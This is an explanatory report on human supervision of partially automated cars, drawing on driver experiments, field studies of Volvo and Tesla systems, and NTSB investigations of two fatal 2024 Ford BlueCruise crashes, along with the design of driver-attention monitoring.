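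The first 30 participants got brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. For this group the test car braked automatically two seconds before impact, and only one person had started to steer by then.

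The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All had read or heard about the system's limits, and 60 had received half an hour of training, with videos, that covered obstacles the car would not detect. Reminders appeared when drivers looked away too much, and helped keep their eyes on the road most of the time. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Many said afterwards that they had realised too late that they needed to act, or had expected the car to do it. One said they had not intervened "because I trusted the car".

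Watching the road was evidently not enough to prevent a crash, though looking away still played some part. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 38% glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. But in a separate group of 16 drivers, who had only written instructions, five hit the rubbish bag after watching the road continuously for those five seconds. These drivers had already seen the same car make a mistake fifteen minutes earlier, when it drifted slowly into the next lane.

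Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response. Those who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some hit the obstacle without touching the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference. Of the 30 drivers with this requirement, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. However, Lee and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel.

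Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car. On a scale of 1 to 7, drivers who hit the obstacle rated their trust in the car to handle it at 6.2 on average, and the others rated theirs at 3.8. The researchers asked after the event, which weakens this evidence, because drivers who had just failed to brake had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the car.

The 28% also shouldn't be used as an estimate for real highways. The participants knew they were in a test, had a backup driver and another experimenter in the car, and faced soft obstacles. Two of the five untrained drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. No group drove by hand, so the experiment can't show how many crashes the automation added. Its more durable finding is that half an hour of smooth driving can outweigh a clear explanation of the system's limits given days or even hours earlier.

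### Losing track of the traffic, and losing practice

A driver has to keep up with the traffic in order to steer. Bainbridge described how people who run industrial plants by hand similarly keep in mind predictions and decisions about what the process is doing, which she called working storage. It takes time to build up, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has only been monitoring an automated process and suddenly has to act must decide with very little information.

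Researchers usually call this knowledge situation awareness, a term most associated with the engineer Mica Endsley. It involves noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Pipkorn and colleagues cite Endsley and Kiris (1995) for the link between automation and an "out-of-the-loop" state in which people have lost situation awareness. They also cite a later definition that calls a driver who watches without steering "on the loop", and one who has stopped watching "out of the loop" even if their hands are on the wheel. These are points on a continuum, so a driver can be partly out of the loop without knowing it. Distrusting the car does not solve this problem, because a driver who looks up at exactly the right moment may still not know whether the next lane is free.

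Skill fades more slowly than attention. In the plants that Bainbridge discussed, an experienced operator could bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshot and corrected back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of when and how strongly to act, so years of monitoring can turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. A driver who has lost skill in this way might swerve too hard round debris and then overcorrect. Takeovers also tend to be needed when something is already wrong, and the person then needs more skill than usual.

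For today's car drivers this is probably the least urgent of the four weaknesses. Most still steer by hand in towns and on ramps, and few had much practice at emergency swerves before automation. It could become more urgent for people who learn to drive in partly automated cars. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

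These observations lead to what Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves people to monitor the system, which they do poorly, and to take over in the most difficult situations, which they get no chance to practice. The most successful systems rarely need a person, so they may require the greatest investment in training, yet car buyers generally get only an owner's manual.

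Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than silently. She argued that when a fault develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A stopped car revealed at highway speed when the vehicle ahead changes lanes clearly belongs in this category, yet the response is still largely left to the driver.

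### When a better system gives a worse result

Whether a more reliable system is safer depends on how much less carefully people watch it. The relationship is simple:

*uncaught failures per hour = failure rate × chance that the driver misses a failure*

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the formula works.

| System fails once in | Driver misses | One uncaught failure in |
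|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1% | 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 10% | 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 5,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | 20,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 100% | 10,000 hours |

Suppose engineers improve a system from one failure per 100 hours to one per 1,000, but the share of failures that drivers miss rises from 1% to 20%. Missed failures then become twice as frequent, rising from one per 10,000 hours to one per 5,000. A tenfold improvement in reliability makes driving safer only if the miss rate rises less than tenfold, which in this example means staying below 10%.

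The miss rate can't rise above 100%, however, which limits the danger. In this example, a system that fails less than once in 10,000 hours is safer than the original even if the driver never looks up. Systems with reliability between these two can be more dangerous than the original, because drivers stop paying attention while the system still fails too often to go unsupervised.

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, but researchers have not shown how fast misses would increase for a driver. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which people looked at rows of six discs and reported when one disc was slightly larger. They caught a smaller share of the larger discs when these appeared in 2% of the rows than when they appeared in 36%. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports the same relationship more generally. It also reports that people trained on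 frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare, which suggests that practice with simulated failures could help drivers.

Victor and colleagues also cite a 2013 meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work. It found that more automation improved routine performance but left people less able to recover when something went wrong. But the analysis compared how much of a job the machine did, and the formula depends on what happens when the machine does the same job with fewer errors.

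Measuring how the rarity of failures affects attention on the road would take a great deal of driving. To observe 100 failures of a system that fails once in 1,000 hours, researchers would need 100,000 hours of use. If they followed each driver for four weeks, at ten hours of automated driving a week, they would need 2,500 drivers. Laboratory experiments avoid this by making failures thousands of times more frequent, but then they can't measure the effect of such rare failures.

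The formula also treats all failures alike. Engineers may fix the common, obvious errors first, such as weaving between faded lines, and leave rare, sudden ones, such as failing to respond to a stopped car. The share of failures that drivers miss would then rise even if they watched as carefully as before. Missed failures also don't always end in a crash, so a system with more of them could still hurt fewer people if they were minor.

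### Whether relief from steering frees attention

Supporters of partial automation argue that it should improve supervision because a driver who doesn't have to stay in lane and keep a gap to the car ahead can look further ahead, scan more widely and arrive less tired. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* sets out one version of this argument, in which automation reduces the risks of high workload in congested traffic or poor visibility.

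Lee and colleagues tested the claim that automation frees drivers' attention. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 drivers travelled along a city street at 30 mph, sometimes driving by hand and sometimes supervising a hands-off system, while an eye tracker recorded when they first looked at each hazard. If the claim is right, they should have spotted hazards sooner with automation. The researchers found no reliable difference in five of the six types of event. In the sixth, a pedestrian walked up to the road from the left and stopped, and drivers looked about half a second sooner with automation. This gives the claim some support, although the pedestrian never stepped into the road.

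When a pedestrian or an oncoming car crossed their path, people supervising the automated system began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later than people driving by hand. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, since the researchers counted any steering movement above two degrees as a reaction, and people driving by hand make small steering movements anyway. But people driving by hand also had more room left before a collision when they reacted, and they were more likely to respond to pedestrians who turned out to be harmless.

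A more plausible reason for this delay than overreliance or a long watch is that caution is easier when driving by hand. A manual driver can ease off the accelerator and carry on, but a supervising driver has to interrupt the system to do the same, and may wait until it is clearly necessary. The drives lasted only about nine minutes, with an event roughly every minute, so the watch was short, and the researchers had told everyone that the system could not detect any hazards, which makes overreliance less likely. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which automatic steering led drivers to look further ahead, as the argument would lead us to expect, but left them less stable when they had to steer round an obstacle.

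The evidence on fatigue is weaker. The volunteers in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* found monitoring hard work, but they were judging a constant stream of vehicles, which is more than most highways demand. Victor and colleagues found that 3 of the 30 drivers who got no reminders reported extreme sleepiness within half an hour, compared with 2 of the 76 who got them. No group drove the same track by hand, so it is unclear how many would have become sleepy anyway. Relief from steering may still help a driver during an hour of tiring, low-speed stop-and-go traffic, though those conditions differ from an empty highway at 75 mph.

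## What drivers do during weeks of everyday use

In the simulator and test-track experiments, people supervised a car for 40 minutes at most and knew that researchers were testing them. Researchers study how behaviour develops in ordinary traffic by lending drivers a car with cameras inside or putting cameras in the drivers' own cars. They note from the video where each driver looks, whether their hands are on the wheel and what else they are doing. Much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The samples are small and the cars are now several years old, but the video shows people using partial automation on everyday trips.

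### A month with a Volvo

In the first Volvo study, ten Massachusetts volunteers each drove an S90 for four weeks as if it were their own. Its Pilot Assist feature combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring and required hands on the wheel. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS reported that after a month these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Disengagement meant handling a phone or the car's controls, or letting go of the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

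IIHS later found mistakes in its video coding, recoded all the Volvo footage and raised both figures, to more than 3 times and 17 times. In the revised paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues also report that drivers using cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving by hand. Automatic steering therefore seems to contribute more to disengagement than automatic speed control does.

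The corrected figures are still uncertain. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from the same ten drivers and added 19 new ones. In the last two weeks, the original ten produced only about an hour of usable highway video with Pilot Assist on. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of it, or less than four minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 88 for the 17-fold figure and from just under 1 to 11 for the threefold figure, so the threefold figure could mean no change. The 17-fold figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the same two weeks, although IIHS's correction notice describes it as a change since the beginning of the study.

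The larger study, published in a journal as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), divided the 29 drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The following table shows how much of their highway driving time they spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling other objects.

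| Group | Weeks | Distracted when driving by hand | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the last two weeks, all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two weeks, groups A and B were distracted only about half as often with the system on as with it off, presumably because it was new and they were watching it. IIHS's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reports the increase for all three groups without limiting it to the last two weeks.

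Group B's increase to 24.7% is based on only about 36 minutes of driving. The 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all spent eating, grooming and the like, so one or two long meals could account for much of the increase.

Group C provides better evidence because it accounted for more than four fifths of all the Pilot Assist hours. From the start, these drivers were distracted about a third of the time. In the first two weeks, their spells of distraction averaged 19 seconds with the system on and 10 seconds when they drove by hand. They differed from groups A and B in several ways. The researchers recruited them for their weekly highway mileage, and their cars had the newest software, which kept steering on stretches where the original version dropped out. Their training also stressed the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard mainly about its limits. The researchers can't separate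 the effects of these differences, but Reagan and colleagues point out that people who drive like group C will have the most influence on safety, because they use the system most.

### Where drivers look

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. The drivers could use Autopilot, Tesla's basic partial automation, as much as they felt comfortable. Reagan and colleagues count this among several field studies in which drivers with partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car, or had less control of the wheel.

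Morando, Gershon and colleagues recorded 16 experienced Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic for *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021). Within seconds of the owners switching Autopilot on, their glances downwards and at the central screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. For *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), the same team built a statistical model of drivers' glances from 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves in calm conditions. Glances away from the road were longer and more frequent with Autopilot on.

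A long glance away from the road is riskier than several short ones because the driver can notice a hazard between short glances. In the earlier cut-out example, the driver had 2.1 seconds to begin braking, and one badly timed glance at the central screen could take up all of that time.

Studies on real roads have had mixed results. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), cites an on-road experiment by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving. Reagan and colleagues describe another on-road study, by McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in which drivers had a higher mental workload with automation than without it after six weeks of practice. On a simple stretch of interstate, though, their workload with automation had fallen since the first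 drive. Drivers may relax on easy roads but keep working hard at supervision on complicated ones.

### Learning the least that satisfies a reminder

Partial systems remind drivers to pay attention, and over a few weeks drivers learn how the reminders work. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. In a month, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

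At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor detected no force for a while, the central screen silently showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond for about 15 seconds, a tone sounded, followed by two more. If the driver still did not respond, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot was unavailable for the rest of the trip (a lockout). Drivers stopped 98% of the reminders at the first, silent stage, after about three seconds on average.

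| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Drivers with a hand on the wheel when a reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had evidently learned the timing of the reminders. A small nudge of the wheel ended a reminder and gave them more time without one, whether or not they had been watching the road. Turning a dial on the steering wheel also worked, and in 3% of cases drivers used a knee or another part of the body. Looking up at the traffic, as a supervising driver should, had no effect on the reminder. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if you train people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

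Two features of the design probably made this worse. About half of the reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it hard enough for the sensor. These drivers learn to treat the message as a sensor fault. The message also drew drivers' eyes away from the traffic because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time just before a reminder and 56% during it.

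In 37% of cases, drivers took both hands off the wheel again within ten seconds of a reminder, and they did this about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. As the weeks went by, they also spent more time looking away and doing other things around the reminders.

The reminders prevented some of the longest lapses. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, but had fewer as the month went on. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them only two seconds later, so some may not have understood what had happened. It is harder to tell whether supervision improved overall, because lapses became shorter but more frequent. The researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. For about a third of the reminders, they couldn't determine where the driver was looking, for example because of darkness or sunglasses.

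### What has changed since these studies

Nudging the steering wheel no longer satisfies every system. In hands-free mode, Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check the driver's eyes, and Tesla has added its cabin camera to its checks. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to make sure that drivers using Autopilot pay more attention (Shepardson, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, Reuters, 2026). Drivers can presumably learn the minimum that satisfies a camera too, which would be a brief look up at the right moment. That would still be more useful than a nudge, because the driver may see something on the road.

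Carmakers can also loosen their monitoring requirements again. Critics cited by InsideEVs say Tesla reduced its eye tracking in a May 2025 update. Some owners had complained of constant alerts even when they were watching the road.

Video studies of the newer systems are scarce. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied a hands-free system on real roads at the moments when it switched itself off. Drivers then took shorter looks at the road and kept switching between it and the instrument panel, apparently to find out what the car was doing. The best evidence on city driving comes from Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews with people who used both Autopilot and an early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Some had become so complacent with Autopilot that they worked on a laptop or went 44 miles without looking up. The interviewers found no such complacency with the early FSD, plausibly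 because it made mistakes too often for anyone to relax. If so, the finding may not apply to the much more capable version on sale in 2026, whose drivers get far fewer reminders that they are needed.

### Whether the system causes the distraction

People also eat and use phones when they drive by hand. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, cites a large US video study that found observable distraction in 52% of ordinary driving. A driver who wants to answer a message may switch the automation on first. The cameras would then record more phone use with the system on, even if the system didn't change how much people use their phones overall.

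If drivers only move multitasking such as eating and phoning into the automated stretches, their total distraction should stay about the same however much they use the system. The Volvo data allow a rough test of this. In group C, the share of driving with Pilot Assist fell from 44% in the first two weeks to 24% in the last two. But the published hours and percentages imply that total distraction barely changed, from 23% to 22%, because these drivers multitasked more while driving by hand.

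In group A, total distraction rose from 11% to about 17%, but mostly during manual driving, which Pilot Assist can't explain. Groups A and B were also much more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in the first two. A fixed wish to multitask could explain this only if the careful drivers had stopped using the system by then. They may have, since Pilot Assist use in group B fell from 2.4 hours to 0.6.

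The immediate change among Tesla owners is compatible with both explanations. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users said they did forbidden things more often with the system on and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. This suggests that the system influences drivers' choices by making distraction seem less risky. Some drivers probably already want to multitask, and the system lets them do it for longer. An experiment could measure how much each explanation contributes by making the system available only on randomly chosen days and comparing each driver's total distraction on days with and without it, but none of these studies did that.

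Partial automation adds to the risk if it leads drivers to type messages they would otherwise have left until later. If they would have typed them anyway, it is presumably better for the system to keep the car in its lane while they do, although Reagan and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated this benefit.

### Drivers asleep on video

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that NBC also found 13 cases of drivers being fined for dangerous use of the driver-assistance system.

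In September Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the videos (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026). He asked what Tesla had told NHTSA about how often drivers disengage and how well the cabin camera works when something blocks it, and what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a safety defect. He requested answers by 30 September. He also objected to a message that Tesla had reportedly begun showing to tired drivers, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which recommends the system when drowsiness makes drivers less able to supervise it.

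The videos are good evidence that a car can continue at highway speed while its driver appears to be asleep. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what fraction of these episodes passing motorists film and post. The 17 videos from 2026 would represent 170 episodes if that fraction were one in ten, and 17,000 if it were one in a thousand. An increase from year to year could come from more sleeping, more Teslas on the road or more interest in filming them. Some clips may be staged, and it is often unclear which system was running, as the car news site Carscoops noted about a video of a woman nodding off in a Tesla Model X.

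Drivers also fall asleep in ordinary cars, but those cars soon leave their lanes, so people seldom have time to film them. Videos of drivers asleep in partly automated cars therefore don't show that automation makes people fall asleep. Automation may save some drivers who would have fallen asleep anyway, because it keeps the car in its lane.

Other sources confirm that some drivers sleep at the wheel but don't measure the behaviour much better. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports that a Tesla driver stopped by Ontario police in Ottawa in November had to pay C$490 for sleeping at the wheel. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (2026), a full-time Uber driver in Wyoming admitted to dozing off with FSD on during long drives home. Troopers never found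 the car in the Colorado case mentioned in the title.

*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* reports a questionnaire for users of partial automation. Seven people, about 1% of respondents, said they slept at least occasionally while the system drove. Some of these answers may be careless, since three of the seven implausibly chose "always" and a few people also reported sleeping while driving by hand. But people who do sleep at the wheel have reason to deny it. The answers about a milder lapse, which more people admitted to, are more informative. Only 62% said they always watched the road with the system on, compared with 79% when driving by hand.

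A proper estimate would need the number of drowsiness detections per hour of use. Tesla may be able to supply part of the answer, since its cars display messages about drowsiness and so evidently detect it.

### Names, advertising and the rule on phones

A driver's idea of what a car can do begins with its name and advertisements. Mueller and colleagues cite surveys by Abraham and colleagues (2017) and Teoh (2020) to support the view that product names lead some drivers to expect the car to drive itself. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) covers a poll of more than 1,000 specialists in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology. Two thirds said that advertising overstated what these systems can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse as the leading safety issue. The poll is weak evidence about what drivers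 believe, because it surveyed specialists and a brake manufacturer paid for it.

A system's name is probably not the main influence on drivers' behavior once they have used the system for a while. Interviewers found less complacency with Full Self-Driving than with Autopilot, the opposite of what the names would suggest. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, IIHS's survey of frequent users, found that about 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPilot, even though the name Super Cruise arguably promises less than Autopilot. Many of the people surveyed had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something forbidden. A name may matter more in the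 first days, before a driver has any experience with the system. The Volvo study provides slight evidence for this, since the group that was distracted from the start was the one that had heard mostly about the system's benefits.

Statements by company leaders can matter as much as the system's name. *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Tesla's chief executive approved of texting with the newest FSD software on, although texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. But Shepardson reported in September 2026 that Tesla officially requires drivers using Autopilot or FSD to be "fully attentive" and keep their hands on the wheel, which rules out typing. A driver who texts with FSD on can still be fined and remains responsible for anything the car fails to notice.

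## How the car checks whether the driver is paying attention

Drivers learn the minimum needed to satisfy a reminder, so it matters what the car accepts as a sign of attention. A driver monitoring system cannot measure attention directly. It infers attention from physical measurements, usually force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes and head. A driver who has stopped following the traffic can still pass either check. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 are good evidence of this. In both cars, the stored data showed that the camera system had classed the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash.

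### What the sensors measure

A steering-force sensor measures torque, the twisting force that a hand puts on the wheel. The software infers from the torque that a hand is on the wheel, and from the hand that the driver is watching the road. Either inference can be wrong. A hand resting lightly on the wheel may produce too little torque to register, as often happened in the Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues. A driver can also hold the wheel properly while reading a message. A more sensitive sensor would reduce only the first error.

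A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention, because it tracks the eyes and head to estimate where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the European safety rating, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move while the face stays forward. A system that can track only the head misses lizard movements, such as a quick look down at the central screen.

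To earn points from Euro NCAP, a carmaker must also show that its camera system works for drivers of all skin tones, for drivers with beards, face masks or clear glasses, and in light from full sun to near darkness. If dark sunglasses stop the system from working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds.

Even a perfect camera would show only where the driver's eyes are pointing. The system's designers have to assume that a driver who faces the windscreen is looking through it, notices what is there and understands it. These assumptions usually hold, but a tired, drunk or daydreaming driver can look straight at a stopped car and fail to react.

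The camera in the 2022 Ford Mach-E monitored the driver only for distraction. A separate drowsiness feature checked for irregularities in the driver's steering, so according to the NTSB it could work only while the driver was steering by hand. It therefore could not detect drowsiness during automated driving, when the driver has the least to do.

### How BlueCruise decides when to warn

The NTSB describes the alert logic of the 2022 cars in enough detail to write it out as steps.

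1. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
2. When the gaze leaves the windscreen, a five-second countdown begins.
3. If the camera detects the gaze on the windscreen again, even for 0.2 seconds, the countdown resets.
4. After five continuous seconds away, the car shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows three seconds later.
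5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel.
6. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

In the hands-required mode, a second timer also runs and triggers a visual warning after 15 seconds without force on the wheel. Some systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, add a lockout after the last step.

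The later steps are for a driver who has collapsed, fallen asleep or become completely absorbed in something else. A driver who keeps glancing up never reaches them, because each glance resets the countdown and the software treats even a long series of looks away as separate, harmless events. The quick reset spares drivers an alert when they have just looked up. Most drivers who look up probably keep watching the road, though the driver in San Antonio did not.

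### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., the Ford's driver was returning to Houston on Interstate 10, following the car's directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

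A woman driving a Chevrolet came upon the Honda first and changed lanes quickly to avoid it. She saw the collision in her mirror between 5 and 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates. The Ford, in hands-free mode, hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Honda overturned and its driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

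The car had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The camera system stored the direction of his gaze for the last five seconds. The following table lists this data with the state of the countdown and the distance to the Honda, calculated for a constant speed of 74.7 mph.

| Time before impact | Driver looks at | Duration | Countdown | Distance to the Honda |
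|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Central screen | 1.4 s | Reaches 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets | 120 m |
| 3.2 s | Central screen | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets | 53 m |
| 1.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | Resets | 7 m |

The driver was looking at the screen for four of the five seconds, but the countdown never came near its five-second limit, so the car gave no alert. The first look may have begun before the recording did, but it also ended before the countdown ran out. The software recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices.

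Hard braking from this speed takes about 80 metres, so when the driver looked up with the Honda 120 metres away, he had about 1.2 seconds to start braking if he was to stop in time. He looked back at the screen after 0.4 seconds, and by the next time he looked up, the Honda was too close for him to stop. The second alert had come when the Honda was about 267 metres away, which gave him 5.6 seconds to start braking. That was early enough to prevent the crash, but a brief look at the road ended the alert.

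Whether a driver can recognise a stopped car in 0.4 seconds may depend on how common hazards are. In laboratory experiments cited by the NTSB, people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, viewers needed no more than about 0.45 seconds to detect most of them. When only 1% did, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A quiet highway at night is much more like the second case. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB also cites, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked up from a task inside the car. They took an average of 2 seconds to respond after looking down for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after looking down for less than 1.1 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver never looked at the road for as long as these drivers took to respond.

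The NTSB attributes the crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation display, and to his overreliance on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the overreliance is an inference from his behaviour and evident familiarity with the system, since he declined to be interviewed. The agency also lists the car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

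### Whether a count of glances would have caught it

A system can add up all of the driver's recent looks away from the road rather than timing only the current one. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, a driver counts as distracted after looking away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. According to the NTSB, only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The current protocol instead ends the episode when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully, and it also gives points for other detection strategies. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories test each car against the reset time its maker declares.

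The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the four seconds in the table to the two looks that set off alerts, each of which had lasted five or eight seconds when the alert began. Even 14 seconds is well over 10, so a car that followed the rule with a two-second reset would apparently have warned him. Nobody has run the Ford's data through such a system, however, and this inference is less certain than the totals suggest.

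The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so the look that triggered it had begun 34 to 37 seconds before impact and was mostly over by the start of the last 30 seconds. But both long looks fit into the 30 seconds that ended with the second alert, and together they lasted at least 10 seconds. The driver would therefore have reached the limit about eight seconds before the crash, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch between the alerts. The NTSB could not determine his pattern of glances before the last five seconds, and the time between the alerts was long enough for several such looks at the road. If one of them had reset the count, he might have reached the limit only in the last few seconds or not at all.

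In the more favourable case, the warning would have come at the same moment as the Ford's second alert, but the system would have improved on the Ford's by requiring the driver to look at the road for two unbroken seconds. After those two seconds, the car would have been about 200 metres from the Honda, and the driver would still have had 3.6 seconds to start braking. A stopped car is hard to tell from a moving one at that distance, but some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and its hazard lights may have been flashing.

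Euro NCAP also requires a warning after a single look away from the road of three to four seconds, instead of Ford's five. Under that rule, each of the two alerts would have come at least a second earlier.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Toyota Prius was disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95, inside a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them, went out of control and hit the barriers. Then a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out, both died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

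The driver was 23 and had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found traces of cannabis use. She had switched to hands-free mode less than a minute and a half before the crash. The car alerted her once, 26 seconds before impact, after she had looked away for at least five seconds. Three seconds after the alert, it recorded her eyes on the road.

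For the last five seconds before impact, the software recorded the driver as looking continuously at the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. A photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding an object that resembles a phone. Investigators tested a similar car and found that the camera system could register a driver looking at a phone in her line of sight as looking at the road. The NTSB concludes that she was probably using a phone, although it could not examine the device and her phone records show no call or text at that moment.

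A stricter timer would probably not have helped, because the software misjudged whether the driver was paying attention. She may have been looking at the phone while the software registered her gaze as on the road. Or she may have been looking at the road, as the software registered, but been too drunk to respond. The record does not show which happened, and she may have done some of each.

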